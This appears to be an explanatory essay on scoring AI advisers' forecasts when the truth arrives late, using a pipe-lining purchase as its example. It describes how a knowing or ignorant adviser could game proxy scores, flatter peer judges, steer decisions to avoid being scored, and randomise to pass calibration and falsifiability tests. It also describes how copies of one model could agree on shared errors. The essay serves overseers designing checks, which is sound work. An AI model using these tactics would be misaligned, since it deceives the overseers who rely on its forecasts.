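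Checking related claims against one another can't expose a false claim that implies the same test results as the truth. For example, linings that slowly leach chemicals pass the heat test 90% of the time, as safe ones do. An adviser that knows a lining will leach can say that it won't, truthfully forecast a 0.9 chance of passing, and correctly give the likelihood of a pass for each kind of lining. All its numbers will agree with each other and with the laboratory's results.

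## Scoring the adviser on stand-in outcomes that resolve later

The department has to finish its tests before December, but evidence about the lining will keep arriving for years. It can tell its adviser today that an independent laboratory will dig up a few lined sections in five years and look for the hairline cracks that come before larger ones. The results will come too late to affect the purchase, but the department can still score the adviser on them.

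The five-year verdict is a good proxy for the fifty-year claim if linings that will last usually get a "sound" verdict and the others usually don't. The department also has to know how often the verdict is wrong in each direction, and the adviser must have no way of influencing the verdict. For example, if the adviser chose which sections the laboratory digs up, it would choose the best ones.

### What a noisy verdict does to an honest forecast

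Suppose a bad lining has a chance e₀ = 0.3 of looking sound after five years, and a safe one has a chance e₁ = 0.1 of looking faulty, perhaps because a crew scratched it. These happen to be the error rates of the heat test. An adviser that gives the lining a probability p of being safe should expect a "sound" verdict with probability

$$p(1-e_1)+(1-p)\,e_0$$

If the adviser believes p is 0.2, its probability for the stand-in outcome is 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42. It gets its best expected Brier score by reporting the probability of the outcome used for scoring, so it should report 42% for a claim it believes is 20% likely.

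With these error rates, an adviser scored against the verdict does best to shift its report towards 75%, unless its belief is already 75%. An adviser that is certain the lining is bad scores best by reporting 30%, and one that is certain it is safe scores best by reporting 90%.

The department could undo the distortion by subtracting 0.3 from the report and dividing by 0.6, as it did to get from the heat test forecast to the fifty-year claim. But this works only if the adviser is distorting its reports. If an honest adviser believes 42% and reports it, the same calculation turns its answer into 20%.

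### Correcting the score

It's better to change the score so that the honest report is the best one. Liu, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show how to do this with any proper scoring rule, using a formula from research on training with mislabelled data. Let S(q, 1) be the ordinary score of a report q when the claim is true and S(q, 0) its score when the claim is false. After a "sound" verdict, the adviser receives

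$$\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(q,1)-e_1\,S(q,0)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

and after a "faulty" verdict it receives

$$\frac{(1-e_1)\,S(q,0)-e_0\,S(q,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

The table applies this to the adviser that believes 20%, using the Brier score, where lower is better.

| | Reports 20% | Reports 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score after "sound" | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary score after "faulty" | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Average ordinary score it expects | 0.29 | 0.24 |
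| Corrected score after "sound" | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Corrected score after "faulty" | −0.26 | 0.10 |
| Average corrected score it expects | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The correction exaggerates the rewards and penalties just enough to cancel the verdict's errors on average. If the lining is safe, an adviser that gave it a 20% chance of being safe gets 0.74 nine times in ten and −0.26 the rest of the time. That averages 0.64, the same Brier score it would get if the department knew the truth.

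However, the correction makes each score noisier. The denominator, 1 − e₀ − e₁, is the proxy's link strength, and the variance of the score grows with the inverse square of the link strength. For an adviser that reports its belief of 20%, the department needs about 42 five-year verdicts to measure the average score as precisely as ten true outcomes would. If it used taste complaints from the trial streets, with a link strength of 0.1, it would need about 1,560. One city buying one lining gets only one verdict, so a national agency that scores the same adviser across many cities has a much better chance of measuring its average score well.

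The department also needs accurate error rates. Suppose half of all bad linings look sound after five years, but the department thinks only 30% do. An adviser that knows the true rate and believes a lining has a 20% chance of being sound gets its best expected score by reporting 47%. So the department shouldn't take the error rates from the adviser, for the same reason that it shouldn't let the adviser supply the likelihoods for the heat test.

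Liu and colleagues' proof assumes that the adviser's information bears on the proxy only through the truth of the claim. An adviser that knows a lot will find this condition hard to meet. Suppose it knows that this lining will leach chemicals but won't crack, so that the laboratory has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Its expected corrected score is then highest if it reports a probability of (0.9 − 0.3)/0.6 = 1 that the lining is safe, even though it knows the lining is bad.

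### Proxies that are themselves probabilities

A proxy doesn't have to be a yes or a no. The laboratory might say that the sections it dug up have a 65% chance of lasting fifty years, and the department could score the adviser by the squared distance from that figure. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when this keeps an adviser honest. If the adviser reports q and the proxy is a random number X, the expected penalty is

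$$E\left[(q-X)^2\right]=\left(q-E[X]\right)^2+\text{Var}(X)$$

The adviser can't affect the second term, so its best report is the average value of the proxy. Honest reporting is best exactly when that average equals the true probability. The laboratory's estimate can be wrong every time, as long as its errors average to zero. If its estimates run ten points too high on average, the adviser's reports will too.

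Even when a proxy's errors cancel out, they make it harder to tell good forecasters from bad ones. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2022) shows this with forecasts of how much a share price will swing on a given day, which nobody can observe directly. Holzmann and Klar simulated 1,000 days and compared the model that had generated the data with a simpler one. The gap between the models was 0.8 standard errors when the proxy was the square of one price change per day, and 4.0 when it used price changes every five minutes. By the same reasoning, the department would do better to dig up sections on twenty streets than on one.

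Witkowski and colleagues tested their method on data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament for US intelligence agencies, covering 426 forecasters and 98 questions about world events. Their proxy was the crowd's average forecast, pushed towards 0 or 1, so that an average of 70% became 84%. They then tried to pick the better of two forecasters from their scores on thirty shared questions. They estimated that they would pick correctly about 73% of the time using proxy scores and about 82% using scores against real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the outcomes, probably because single outcomes are noisy.

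So a crowd's answers can stand in for real outcomes reasonably well when the crowd is usually right. Liu and colleagues found that the majority was right on 90% to 96% of the tournament's yes-or-no questions, but only 58% of the time on some of the trivia and art price questions in their other data. Nobody knows which of these rates would be closer to a crowd's accuracy about a fifty-year lining.

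### Scoring forecasters against one another

When the department has no laboratory verdict, it can use other people's answers instead. Liu and colleagues treat another forecaster's prediction as the noisy verdict and estimate its error rates from how often forecasters agree across many questions. The principal only needs to know whether more than half of the claims are true. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the resulting scores correlated with the true Brier scores but were roughly 20% too low.

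Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used such scores to rank forecasters without looking at any outcomes, then combined the forecasts of roughly the top tenth. These combined forecasts were consistently more accurate than standard ways of combining everyone's, and five different scoring methods did about equally well. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project that collects forecasts of whether scientific findings will hold up when somebody repeats the study, has tried the same approach and describes finding a stand-in with known error rates as the remaining challenge.

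All of these methods assume that forecasters make mistakes independently. Two independent judges who are each right 99% of the time will agree on about 98% of yes-or-no questions, so an overseer who sees 98% agreement will conclude that the judges are almost never wrong. Copies of one AI model can agree that often while being wrong on 40% of the questions, because they make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues say that if forecasters share side information that lets them coordinate, no method can get the truth out of them without access to the real outcomes.

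### Reciprocal scoring

In *reciprocal scoring*, forecasters predict the judgment of another group. In the full version, an organiser splits the forecasters into two groups and rewards each forecaster more the closer her group's median is to the other group's. The other group is also trying to work out the truth, so each forecaster's best guess about its judgment should be close to her best guess about the world.

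Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea in two studies. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes how they worked. In the first, the researchers recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks and assigned them at random to one of three schemes:

- Forecasters in the control group had no reward for accuracy.
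- Others earned money according to a proper scoring rule, once the outcomes were known.
- The rest earned money by predicting what a separate team of superforecasters would say.

People who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the control group. In the second study, forecasters estimated how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent. Nobody can observe those numbers, because a country can't both adopt a policy and not adopt it.

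This is encouraging, but the first study didn't have two groups of equals predicting each other. Lehmann notes that participants may have taken superforecasters to be close to the truth. A department has no such panel for pipe linings. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding honesty without knowing the truth and doesn't yet recommend any for policy or business. The evidence is limited, and most of the methods are too complicated for the people who would have to respond to them.

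An expert who is rewarded for matching other people's answers may do better by giving a wrong one. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give the example of asking which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so an expert should say Florida too to get the reward. Similarly, students who grade one another's essays can agree very well by checking only the grammar. Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking experts for both their own answer and the answer less expert people would give, assuming that experts can predict the others' mistakes.

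An AI adviser may have far more knowledge of polymers than any engineer on the reference panel. If it assigns the lining a 20% chance of being safe and predicts that the engineers will say 80%, an honest answer has a squared error of 0.36 against theirs, while a flattering answer of 80% has none. Scoring the adviser this way would make it very good at predicting what engineers think.

Replacing the engineers with AI systems removes the gap in knowledge, but it can also remove the check. If every judge is a copy of the adviser, each can predict the others' answers from its own, so they all get nearly perfect scores whether or not what they say about the lining is true. Adding a few outsiders doesn't help much, because in a panel of fifteen copies and five human engineers, the copies determine the median.

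Judges from different developers would be better, but they may have learned from much the same texts and share errors, as Rhodes's four models sometimes did. Before relying on a panel, the department could ask the judges about old linings whose fate is known and count how often they are wrong together. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 18%, the second judge adds little to the first.

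### Whether early accuracy shows who is right later

Another option is to judge an adviser's long-term claims by its record on short-term ones. This requires some evidence that people who are right about next year are also right about the distant future. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that for existential risks, feedback on accuracy is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement. They also argue that better forecasts of existential risk would be very valuable even if the gains extended only one to five years ahead.

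In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on the short-term questions that had resolved, and that accuracy on those questions had little to do with how much long-term risk a person saw.

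Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median expert expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, but it happened in 2025. The experts' smaller error could count in their favour, but a person can be wrong about when AI will master competition mathematics and right about whether it will kill everyone, or the reverse.

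The follow-up covered only about three years, and nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100. It shows that short-term accuracy didn't separate the two camps, but not that it never could. The department needs to know how often the adviser with the better short-term record is also right about the long term, and nobody has measured this for its problem. If the figure were 55%, learning which adviser has the better record would raise the department's confidence in that adviser's long-term claim only from 50% to 55%. The department might estimate the figure by comparing engineers' early predictions about linings installed in the 1980s with what happened later.

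### Company earnings forecasts

Company managers have been in the adviser's position for decades. They know more about their firm than investors do, they often gain from a higher share price, and the forecasts they publish resolve within a few months. Investors can therefore score a manager repeatedly, although each forecast covers only one quarter or year and the share price depends on a much longer future.

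In *The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (2003), Hutton, Miller and Skinner studied what makes investors believe managers' earnings forecasts. Bad news moved share prices whether or not the manager added anything, but good news moved them only when it came with forward-looking statements that investors could later verify, such as a sales forecast. Vague talk about a strong outlook didn't make good news more credible, and managers used it about equally often with good and bad news.

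We would expect this if investors suspect managers of wanting to look good. A manager with weak results may be able to reach a promised profit by delaying an expense. If she has also promised a sales figure, she has to get that right too, so a false promise is more likely to be exposed. The study supports asking an adviser for predictions that its claim implies, but share prices reflect what investors believed, and investors may be wrong about whom to believe.

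*Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2005) found that managers with a motive to mislead biased their forecasts more when investors would find the bias harder to detect. Detection is harder where earnings are hard to predict, because a deliberate exaggeration then looks like bad luck.

The harder a firm's earnings are to forecast, the longer a manager can overstate them without being detected. Suppose she overstates earnings by 5% every quarter. If honest forecasts for her firm typically miss by 5% in either direction, the bias will reach twice its standard error after four quarters. If they typically miss by 20%, it will take 64 quarters, or sixteen years, and she will probably have left by then.

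The department has most reason to worry about an adviser's claims on subjects where even an honest adviser would often be wrong. A five-year verdict with a link strength of 0.1 makes an adviser's dishonesty hard to tell from honest error, just as volatile earnings do for a manager's.

### When the proxy parts from the outcome

Medicine has a famous case of a proxy that seemed excellent but failed. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and in the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported the results for two of them in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991).

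The researchers first gave the patients the drugs and kept only those whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had improved the proxy in every patient but made death about 2.4 times as likely.

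An adviser that predicted in 1985 that these drugs would suppress irregular beats would have scored very well, and anyone who trusted it for that reason would have harmed patients. Irregular beats did correlate with death in untreated patients, but the correlation no longer held once a drug changed the beats directly.

The error rates in the surrogate formula can go wrong in the same way. The department might measure them on linings from the 1990s, whose makers had no reason to care about a five-year inspection. Once the department announces the inspection, a manufacturer might add a flexible top layer that shows no hairline cracks while the material underneath decays. The share of bad linings that look sound could then rise from 30% to 90%, and the department could learn nothing from the verdict, because safe linings also look sound 90% of the time.

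It helps to use several proxies that depend on different mechanisms, such as cracks, chemicals in the water and the strength of the bond to the iron, and to leave the adviser uncertain which will count. The department should also remeasure the error rates on recent linings, since a good proxy becomes less reliable as people learn to aim at it.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A proxy can also fail because the forecast itself affects the outcome. Suppose the adviser says the lining will probably crack within five years. The department sends crews to reinforce the weak joints, the pipes hold, and the adviser gets a bad score for a useful warning. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising COVID-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing.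 In a simple version, the government acts whenever the forecast puts the chance of many cases above one half, and many cases occur if and only if it doesn't act. High and low forecasts are then both wrong, so no correct forecast exists.

The forecaster can avoid this by forecasting both what will happen if the government acts and what will happen if it doesn't. Both forecasts can be correct, as long as they affect cases only through the government's decision. The department could likewise ask how the lining will do with and without yearly repairs.

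But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules still fail in general, even for conditional forecasts, because the adviser can influence which of its forecasts the department scores. Suppose the adviser believes that the lining has a 70% chance of lasting and that new iron pipes have a 99% chance. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 for the lining and 0.0099 for the iron pipes. An adviser that optimizes only its score should therefore say that the lining has a 10% chance, so that the city buys iron pipes and the department never scores the lining forecast.

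In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study which payments would make an expert honest about both the best choice and its likely result. One of Boeken and colleagues' solutions is to base the payment on how well the client does, plus a proper score for accuracy. The adviser then gains nothing by steering the client to a worse option because it is more predictable. But this requires measuring how well the client did, which is the original problem for a fifty-year lining.

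A client can also score its advisers in a way that doesn't depend on its decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) considers a company choosing which of two products to make. Normally the company could keep its advisers honest only by sometimes choosing at random, because otherwise it would never see the result of the product they advised against. Instead, it collects noisy evidence about the products, keeps this evidence secret and asks the advisers to predict it. It can score them immediately and then choose whichever product looks best.

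In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each piece of evidence pointed to the right answer two-thirds of the time, and AI agents trained on these scores learned to perform about as well as an ideal reasoner with all the evidence. The department could run the heat test in secret and have the adviser forecast the result before the purchase. This would prevent the adviser from influencing what gets scored, but a lining that leaches would still pass the test.

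### Scores that arrive too late

A score that arrives in five years can influence the adviser now only if the adviser expects it to count. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule stays proper if the principal applies it only some of the time, so an adviser with no other motive should still be honest if there is even a small chance that the score will count. But the incentive shrinks in proportion to that chance. When the link strength is 0.6, claiming 75% for a lining that the adviser privately gives 25% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.09. If there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone will still be using the adviser when the verdict arrives, the expected penalty falls to 0.018.

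The department could make the score five times as large to compensate. That works only if the adviser will still want something in five years that the department can give or withhold. AI developers often replace a model within a year or so, and it isn't clear whether a model would care what happens to its successor. The developer will probably still exist, so the city could hold back part of its fee until the laboratory reports. That would give the developer a reason to train for accuracy on such claims, if it expects to still exist then and the sum is large enough to matter.

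Some outcomes would prevent a forecaster from being paid for predicting them. Lehmann's example is a consultant whom a firm will pay at the end of the quarter for estimating its risk of bankruptcy. She maximizes her expected pay by saying zero, because if the firm fails she won't be paid whatever she said. Experts on global catastrophes are in the same position. Someone who wants an honest answer about such a risk has to pay before the outcome is known, and so has to score the answer against other people's judgments or existing evidence.

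A late result is still useful for the next decision. The department should record the adviser's forecasts now, even if the adviser will be gone by the time the laboratory reports. In 2031, another city considering the same kind of lining can then see how often linings that passed the heat test had started to crack, giving it better error rates than the department had.

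## How an adviser that knows nothing can pass the tests

Suppose the adviser has no idea how linings age but wants the city to rely on it anyway. The department might not expose it even by collecting written predictions and scoring them regularly. Economists have proved that, under some conditions, an uninformed adviser can choose its predictions partly at random and pass any test that an honest expert would pass.

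### Passing a calibration test

A calibration test passes any adviser whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen. This demands less than it seems to. Take three forecasters in a town where it rains every second day, an example adapted from Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*:

| Forecast on dry days | Forecast on rainy days | Calibrated? | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
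|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 0% | 100% | Yes | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | No | 0.01 |

The forecaster who says 10% and 90% is far more useful than the one who always says 50%, but she fails the test because it never rains on her 10% days and always rains on her 90% days.

Always saying 50% wouldn't be calibrated in a town where it rains one day in five, so a forecaster that knows nothing has to adjust its forecasts. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that it can end up calibrated whatever the weather does, as long as it randomises. If it didn't randomise, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would miss by at least 50 points.

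In one randomised method, the forecaster searches its record for two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 41%, where it has rained too often on the 40% days and too rarely on the 41% days. It then picks one of the two at random. Rain makes the record worse if the forecaster picked 40% and better if it picked 41%, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right odds, the errors roughly cancel whatever the weather. Such a pair always exists unless some forecast already matches its record, because a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low.

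The overseer could also look for patterns. If the weather alternates between two rainy days and two dry ones, a constant forecast of a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, on even days and on odd days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Checking more patterns doesn't solve the problem, though. Foster and Vohra's survey reports a proof that for any list of patterns that computers could check, even an infinite one, some forecasting method ends up calibrated on all of them.

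### Why a better test doesn't help

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the problem from calibration to almost any practical test. Suppose the overseer reaches a verdict after a fixed time, and an expert who states the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing can also give itself at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the outcomes are.

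The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the weather. If the opponent had to reveal its plan first, the forecaster could work out the true probabilities from the plan, announce them, and pass 95% of the time. This works even if the plan is to toss a coin between a wet year and a dry one, because that plan still gives each day a definite chance of rain. By a standard theorem about such games, a player who can randomise does as well by choosing first as by choosing second. So the forecaster has a random strategy that passes 95% of the time without knowing the plan.

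Keeping the test secret doesn't help on its own, because a random choice among several such tests is itself a test of the same kind. A proper scoring rule doesn't help either. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect when forecasting a fair coin but would be poor for forecasting sunrises, so the overseer must know how predictable the events are to judge the score. Foster and Vohra conclude that such rules are good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one.

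Sandroni's theorem proves that a strategy exists but doesn't show that anyone can compute it. Foster and Vohra describe a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do quickly. But some tests are much easier to beat.

### Ruling out one sequence in a million

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The department could apply this idea by paying only for falsifiable theories. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2011) analyses such a contract, in which an adviser earns a reward u for delivering a falsifiable theory and pays a penalty d if the data ever contradict it.

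Any theory could turn out wrong, so an ignorant adviser that judges every choice by its worst outcome would never deliver a fixed theory if d were larger than u. But suppose the theory concerns twenty coin flips. The adviser draws one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences at random and announces that it won't occur. The coin may be fair or loaded. Either way, the chance that the flips match the adviser's sequence is 1 in 1,048,576. Even if the penalty is a million times the reward, the expected penalty is only

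$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\,u}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.95\,u$$

so the adviser comes out ahead. If the department raises the penalty, the adviser can make its theory about thirty flips, and the chance of a contradiction falls below one in a billion.

The department could require the theory to keep ruling things out forever. The adviser would then exclude one sequence of the first twenty flips, one of the next twenty-one, one of the twenty-two after that, and so on. The chance that any of these sequences ever occurs is still less than 1 in 524,288.

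For the lining, the adviser might describe one possible pattern of which of the twenty sections on a trial street crack within five years, then predict that exactly this pattern will not occur. The prediction is dated and precise, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the lining is safe.

### What the honest expert has to risk

Requiring the adviser to rule out more would not be enough. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in the working-paper version of *Falsifiability*, explain why with an urn containing balls of n colours. The adviser must name a colour that won't be drawn. An honest expert who has looked into the urn names the rarest colour, which is drawn with probability at most 1/n. An ignorant adviser picks a colour at random and is wrong with probability 1/n.

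With ten colours, the honest expert will accept the contract in every case only if the penalty is at most ten times the reward. But at that penalty, the ignorant adviser doesn't lose on average either. The same problem arises if both have to rule out three colours, because both can then face a 3 in 10 risk.

Honest experts need this protection because the colours might all be equally common, and then looking into the urn doesn't help. The contract could work if honest experts learned more before committing. Suppose they could look at the drawn ball and so rule out nine colours without risk. The department could then demand nine exclusions and set the penalty at five times the reward. An honest expert would earn u, while an ignorant one would lose 3.5u on average. So it may help to let the adviser run tests first and then demand predictions that are safe only for someone who has run them.

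The trick also works on stated probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, describe a contract for forecasting a single event, under which an honest expert expects to gain at least 0.1 whatever the true probability. Anyone who picks a fixed number without knowing the probability risks losing at least 0.4. Applied to the heat test, the payments for two neighbouring forecasts would be:

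| Stated chance of passing | Payment if the pipes pass | Payment if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | −1.15 |
| 49% | −1.14 | 1.34 |
| A coin toss between the two, on average | 0.11 | 0.10 |

So an ignorant adviser can toss a coin and expect a profit whether the pipes pass or fail. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if payments have a limit and the adviser cares less about the distant future than about the present, any contract that offers an honest expert a sure expected profit also offers one to an ignorant adviser who uses this kind of strategy.

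### A contract that does separate them

In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni distinguish verification contracts, which reward an adviser later if the data fit its theory, from refutation contracts, which penalise it later if they don't. No verification contract can both attract honest experts and deter ignorant ones.

A verification contract can even discourage an adviser from learning. Suppose it pays 1 if the results fall within a range that the adviser's theory gives a 95% chance. If learning the truth costs 0.01, an informed adviser earns 0.94 on average. An ignorant adviser can guarantee itself a higher average by choosing at random which theory to report, so a cautious adviser wouldn't learn the truth.

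Popper's contract is a refutation contract, and it fails as well. But Olszewski and Sandroni found another one that works. Their example concerns swans, and for the lining it would go as follows:

1. The adviser gives its full theory of when the lining might crack.
2. The department finds a year so late that, according to the theory, there is at most a 1% chance that the first crack will come after it.
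3. The department pays the adviser 0.10 now.
4. If the first crack does come after that year, the adviser pays 1.

The year in step 2 always exists, because under any theory the chance of a first crack after a given year becomes tiny if that year is late enough. An honest expert expects to gain at least 0.09. An ignorant adviser can randomise among theories, but at least 90% of the theories it might announce must have their cutoff before some distant year. If the lining stays sound until then and cracks later, the adviser expects to lose at least 0.80. An ignorant adviser that judges by the worst case will therefore turn the contract down.

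The contract isn't practical for the city. It punishes an ignorant adviser only if the lining lasts a very long time and then cracks, which Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge as a weakness. They also describe a more complex contract that catches the adviser in many more cases. Both require an overseer who can wait indefinitely and an adviser that still cares about the penalty when it arrives. An adviser that thinks late cracks are unlikely might also take the 0.10 and risk the penalty.

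The contract shows why the department should ask for a complete theory at the start, including what the adviser would predict in futures that may never happen. Shmaya proved that an ignorant expert can pass practically any test that compares only the forecasts it actually made with what happened.

### Limiting which theories the adviser may offer

Sandroni's proof depends on the adviser being free to announce any theory. In Pomatto's *Testable forecasts* (2021), the overseer accepts only theories of a certain kind. The overseer also creates an imaginary benchmark forecaster, who starts out unsure which of the allowed theories is right and averages over them. The adviser passes if the actual results were more likely under its forecast than under the benchmark's.

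Suppose engineers are confident that the city's lined joints leak independently, all with the same probability, and the adviser has to name that probability. The benchmark treats every leak rate as equally likely at the start. If 20 of 100 joints leak, the adviser passes only if it named a rate between about 12% and 29%. An expert who knows that the true rate is 20% passes about 97% of the time, while an adviser that picks a rate at random passes about 17% of the time. With 1,000 joints, the random adviser's chance of passing falls to about 7%.

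If any theory were allowed, an ignorant adviser could copy the benchmark's forecast, exclude one random sequence of results and spread that sequence's probability over the others. Every other sequence would then be slightly more likely under the adviser's forecast than under the benchmark's, so the adviser would almost certainly pass. An adviser that has to name a single leak rate can't do this. Pomatto proves that this kind of test works exactly when some way of averaging over the allowed theories gives forecasts very different from those of any single allowed theory.

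Another test, from *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010), requires the adviser to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. The test allows only theories that a forecaster can learn from data, and after a while new data must hardly change the forecaster's predictions about the distant future.

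An informed expert knows how much data it needs, but an ignorant one has to guess. Suppose the leak rate changes with groundwater that rises and falls over several years. An adviser that promises a precise long-run rate after one year may have seen only a dry spell. Whatever later date it names, some allowed process would take longer to learn. Al-Najjar and colleagues also prove that no such test can work if the expert may offer any theory it likes.

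### Making a sceptic commit

An adviser that knows nothing can also avoid being wrong by never committing itself. If a lining passes every inspection for thirty years, the adviser can still say that this proves nothing about next year. It is right that no number of clean inspections can prove that a lining will never crack, but it can say so without knowing anything about linings.

*Claim Validation* (2014) finds that experts can strategically avoid rejection if they are allowed to remain sceptical about any general claim, but that an overseer can test them if they must accept claims with enough support as probably true. For example, if an adviser must say that a lining with enough clean inspections will probably last, a later crack counts against the adviser.

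So the department could ask how many clean inspections would make the adviser 90% confident in the lining. An honest adviser might still give a high number, since late cracks may show no early signs. But if no inspection programme could reach that number, the department knows that inspections won't help it judge this adviser.

### Contradictions that nobody can prove

A theory can also be false without anyone being able to show it. In *Tractable Falsifiability*, Gradwohl and Shmaya (2013) compare testing a theory to a court case in which a plaintiff has to prove that the evidence contradicts the theory. They propose that whenever an observation contradicts a theory, there should be a proof short enough for the court to check.

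Suppose the adviser claims that the city's engineers always choose linings by one fixed ranking. If they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, those three choices disprove the claim. Suppose instead it claims that each choice is the top option in at least one of two rankings. With twenty linings there are about 3 × 10³⁶ pairs of rankings, and the critic would have to show that none of them fits the engineers' choices. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, some false claims of this kind have no short disproof. Gradwohl and Shmaya find that a court that can question the plaintiff can settle more of these cases.

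This repair protects the department against theories so complicated that nobody notices when they fail. It wouldn't stop an adviser from ruling out a random sequence of coin flips, because everyone could see at once if that sequence occurred.

### Adding a second adviser

A second adviser can help much more. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one in a limited time, with any desired level of confidence. The overseer doesn't need to know anything about the process beforehand.

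Suppose an informed adviser gives each of twenty samples a 90% chance of passing and an ignorant one gives each 50%. If 18 pass, the result was about 1,600 times as likely under the informed forecast:

$$\frac{0.9^{18}\times0.1^{2}}{0.5^{20}}\approx 1{,}574$$

An ignorant adviser can give some probability to every possible outcome, but someone who knows the odds will usually give more to the actual one. Excluding a random sequence would raise the ignorant adviser's probability for the other sequences by about one part in a million, which is too little to make up the difference.

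The advisers have to submit their forecasts separately. If the ignorant adviser knows both how its rival makes forecasts and how the department will compare them, it again faces a known test that it can beat. If neither adviser knows the truth, each can produce forecasts that pass, as Foster and Vohra report from later work by Olszewski and Sandroni. Two copies of one AI model could easily both lack that knowledge.

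The department may not need to find out which advisers are informed. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, consider an overseer who makes many decisions and knows what it would do without advice. After an agreed grace period, the overseer dismisses the adviser for good if average results fall below what it would have got on its own. An overseer with unlimited patience does almost as well as it possibly could with an informed expert, and only slightly worse with an ignorant one than it would have done alone. The department could use this arrangement for weekly decisions about which streets to inspect, but not for a lining that it buys once and judges fifty years later.

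### Which assumptions hold for an AI adviser

None of this work involves AI systems, but we can compare its assumptions with what we know about them.

| Assumption | Does it hold for an AI adviser? |
|---|---|
| The adviser may offer any theory | Not for pipes, because engineers know a good deal about how polymers age. It comes closer to holding for questions that few people have studied |
| There is only one expert | Only if the overseer consults just one, or several copies of the same model |
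| The ignorant adviser judges every choice by its worst outcome | Probably not |
| The overseer can't tell that the adviser chose at random | Only partly, because the overseer can ask several copies |

The third assumption matters more for the repairs than for the impossibility results. A bolder adviser would accept any contract that the most fearful one would accept, but it may also take a test that deters the fearful one. Suppose an ignorant adviser gains 10 if the department trusts it and loses 1 if it fails the test. With a 30% chance of passing, it gains 2.3 on average by taking the test. The department should therefore ask how often an ignorant adviser would pass, and shouldn't treat willingness to take the test as a sign of knowledge.

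Because of the fourth assumption, the department can ask ten fresh copies of the adviser the same question, which it couldn't do with a human expert. If each copy rules out a different pattern of cracks, the adviser is probably guessing. If they all rule out the same pattern, that proves little, because they may share an arbitrary habit. An adviser with such a habit would nearly always pass, since no one is choosing which pipes crack in order to make it fail.

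### Writing predictions that a guesser would fail

For each prediction, the department should estimate how often an ignorant adviser would be right (g) and how often an honest expert would be right (h). If the adviser earns u for making a prediction and pays d if it is wrong, the honest expert gains on average and the ignorant adviser loses when

$$\frac{u}{1-g}<d<\frac{u}{1-h}$$

| Prediction | Ignorant adviser right, g | Honest expert right, h | Penalties that separate them |
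|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern in 1,048,576 won't occur | 99.9999% | at least 99.9999% | none below 1,048,576u |
| The result of the heat test | 60% | at least 70% | 2.5u to 3.3u |
| Which of ten linings will crack first | 10% | 60% | 1.1u to 2.5u |

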